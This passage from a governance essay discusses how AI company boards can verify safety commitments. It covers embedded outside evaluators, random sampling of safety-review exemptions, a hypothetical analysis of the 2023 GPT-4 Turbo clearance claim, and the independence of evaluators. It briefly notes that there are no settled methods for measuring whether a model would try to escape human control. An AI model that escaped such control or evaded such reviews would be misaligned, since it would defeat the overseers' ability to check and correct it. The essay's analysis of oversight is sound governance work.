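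Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which they can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The limits on publishing matter for claimed exemptions, because the evidence may be a remark someone remembers or a line in a chat.

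Transluce has the best access to the directors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive its complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take concerns directly to the committee if OpenAI's managers don't resolve them. But the pilot lasts only six weeks, OpenAI approves the staff and decides what they may see, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

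OpenAI's four pilots mostly concern how models behave and whether the company's tests and monitors would detect misbehaviour. A model can behave well in all of them even if the company skipped a required review. METR's role at Anthropic is closer to what a board needs, because Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that embedded evaluators verify whether companies keep their safety commitments. Any of these evaluators could check the register of releases against the reviews on file, which would take a few days.

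Evaluators can also review models on a fixed schedule. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a fixed month. An executive cannot avoid such a review by calling a model experimental or unreleased. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing a finished model shortly before launch could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which began much earlier in development.

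### Checking a sample of exemptions

Suppose a company logs 40 exemptions in a year and 2 of them are unsound. A director picks 10 at random and checks each one at its source, by calling the lawyer, opening the test files and reading the clause. The chance that the sample misses both unsound exemptions is 30/40 × 29/39, or about 56%, so the director has a 44% chance of finding at least one. Checking 20 raises that to 76%. To reach 95%, the director would have to check 31 of the 40.

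These figures apply only if the director always recognises an unsound exemption. A director who recognises one only 70% of the time and checks 20 exemptions has a 58% chance of finding a problem.

Someone on the board's staff should read every exemption form, since forty half-page forms take only an afternoon. Checking the forms against their sources takes longer, so staff should do that for a sample. The sample should include every exemption that concerns a top model, relies on legal advice or came after the company had set a launch date, plus a few others picked at random so that nobody can learn which kinds go unchecked. If any exemption in the sample proves unsound, staff should check the rest.

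None of this helps with an exemption that somebody granted orally. It never enters the log, so a director could check all 40 entries without finding it. The only way to catch it is to compare releases with reviews.

### The 2023 clearance claim under these rights

Murati testified that she checked Altman's statement about GPT-4 Turbo with Kwon and then made sure the model went through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). The table covers a hypothetical case in which she instead believed Altman and planned to release the model without a DSB review. It assumes that the rest of her account is accurate.

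| Right | What it would probably have done |
|---|---|
| Register of releases | Shown GPT-4 Turbo with no DSB review and no exemption beside it, though only after the launch unless someone checked planned releases too |
| Signed exemption | Made someone write down which rule excused the model, and probably call Kwon before signing |
| Clearance from the lawyer | Exposed the conflict at once, because Kwon would have had to confirm the advice himself |
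| Test results and staff | Shown that the DSB had no file on the model, and let directors ask its members whether they had seen it |
| The board's own lawyer and engineers | Let someone question Kwon without revealing the directors' doubts about Altman |
| Power to hold a release | Detected nothing, but kept the model back while somebody called Kwon |
| Employee channel | Given Murati or Kwon a direct way to tell the directors before launch, if either had noticed the conflict |
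| Outside evaluators | Caught it only if their job included comparing releases with reviews |

A message from Kwon would have been the quickest and easiest of these checks. But someone has to know that a clearance has been claimed before asking the lawyer to confirm it, and in 2023 only Altman and Murati may have known. The register works even if nobody mentions the claim, so it protects better against a clearance that people discuss only in private.

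### Objections

Most of these checks can happen while the tests are running, and a lawyer can write an email in minutes, though executives will object that the checks delay launches. If directors learn from a register that a model still needs three weeks of tests, the company's own rules caused that delay. Holding a model back can also set a company back less than expected. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Some harmless models will still be late, and a competitor may gain from that. The directors can accept the risk of releasing early and sign an exemption, as long as they do so knowingly.

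Leaks are a more serious worry. Test results can show an attacker what a model is good at, and a competitor could learn from the training details that Anthropic redacted. Few of these details need to go in the register or the exemption forms. Directors already owe the company confidentiality, and they can read the rest on company premises without taking copies. Directors whose businesses buy from OpenAI or compete with it are a harder case, and that conflict is a reason to choose others for the safety committee.

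Even directors who know little about machine learning can see that a review is missing, that a lawyer denies giving the cited advice, or that someone signed an exemption the day after launch. They need expert help to judge whether a model has become "significantly" better at cyberattacks, and even experts may disagree. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A board with verification rights can therefore detect a skipped review much more easily than a review that reached the wrong answer.

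A board may also be unable to remove a CEO who ignores it, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023. But holding one model for two weeks threatens staff and investors far less than firing the CEO does, and Kolter testified that management accepted the SSC's requests. OpenAI must also give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the SSC's power, and disputes under the memorandum go to a San Francisco court. If a CEO released a model that the committee had halted, OpenAI would arguably be in breach of its agreement with the state. Directors may still not use the power against a popular CEO when billions of dollars depend on a launch.

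The objection about evaluators is the hardest to answer. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. OpenAI's choice of Goodfire raises a related question, because The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down.

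Sarbanes-Oxley addresses a similar problem in accounting, where companies also pay their own auditors. The audit committee hires the auditor and sets the fee, and an audit firm generally cannot keep a client whose new CEO or finance chief worked on that client's audit for the firm within the previous year. A safety committee could likewise choose the evaluators, sign two- or three-year contracts with them, and require management to get its consent before cutting off their access. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

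These terms would protect evaluators from an annoyed executive, but not from a board that wanted to remove them. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank cannot remove its examiners, because a statute gives them access, whereas METR's access comes from Anthropic itself.
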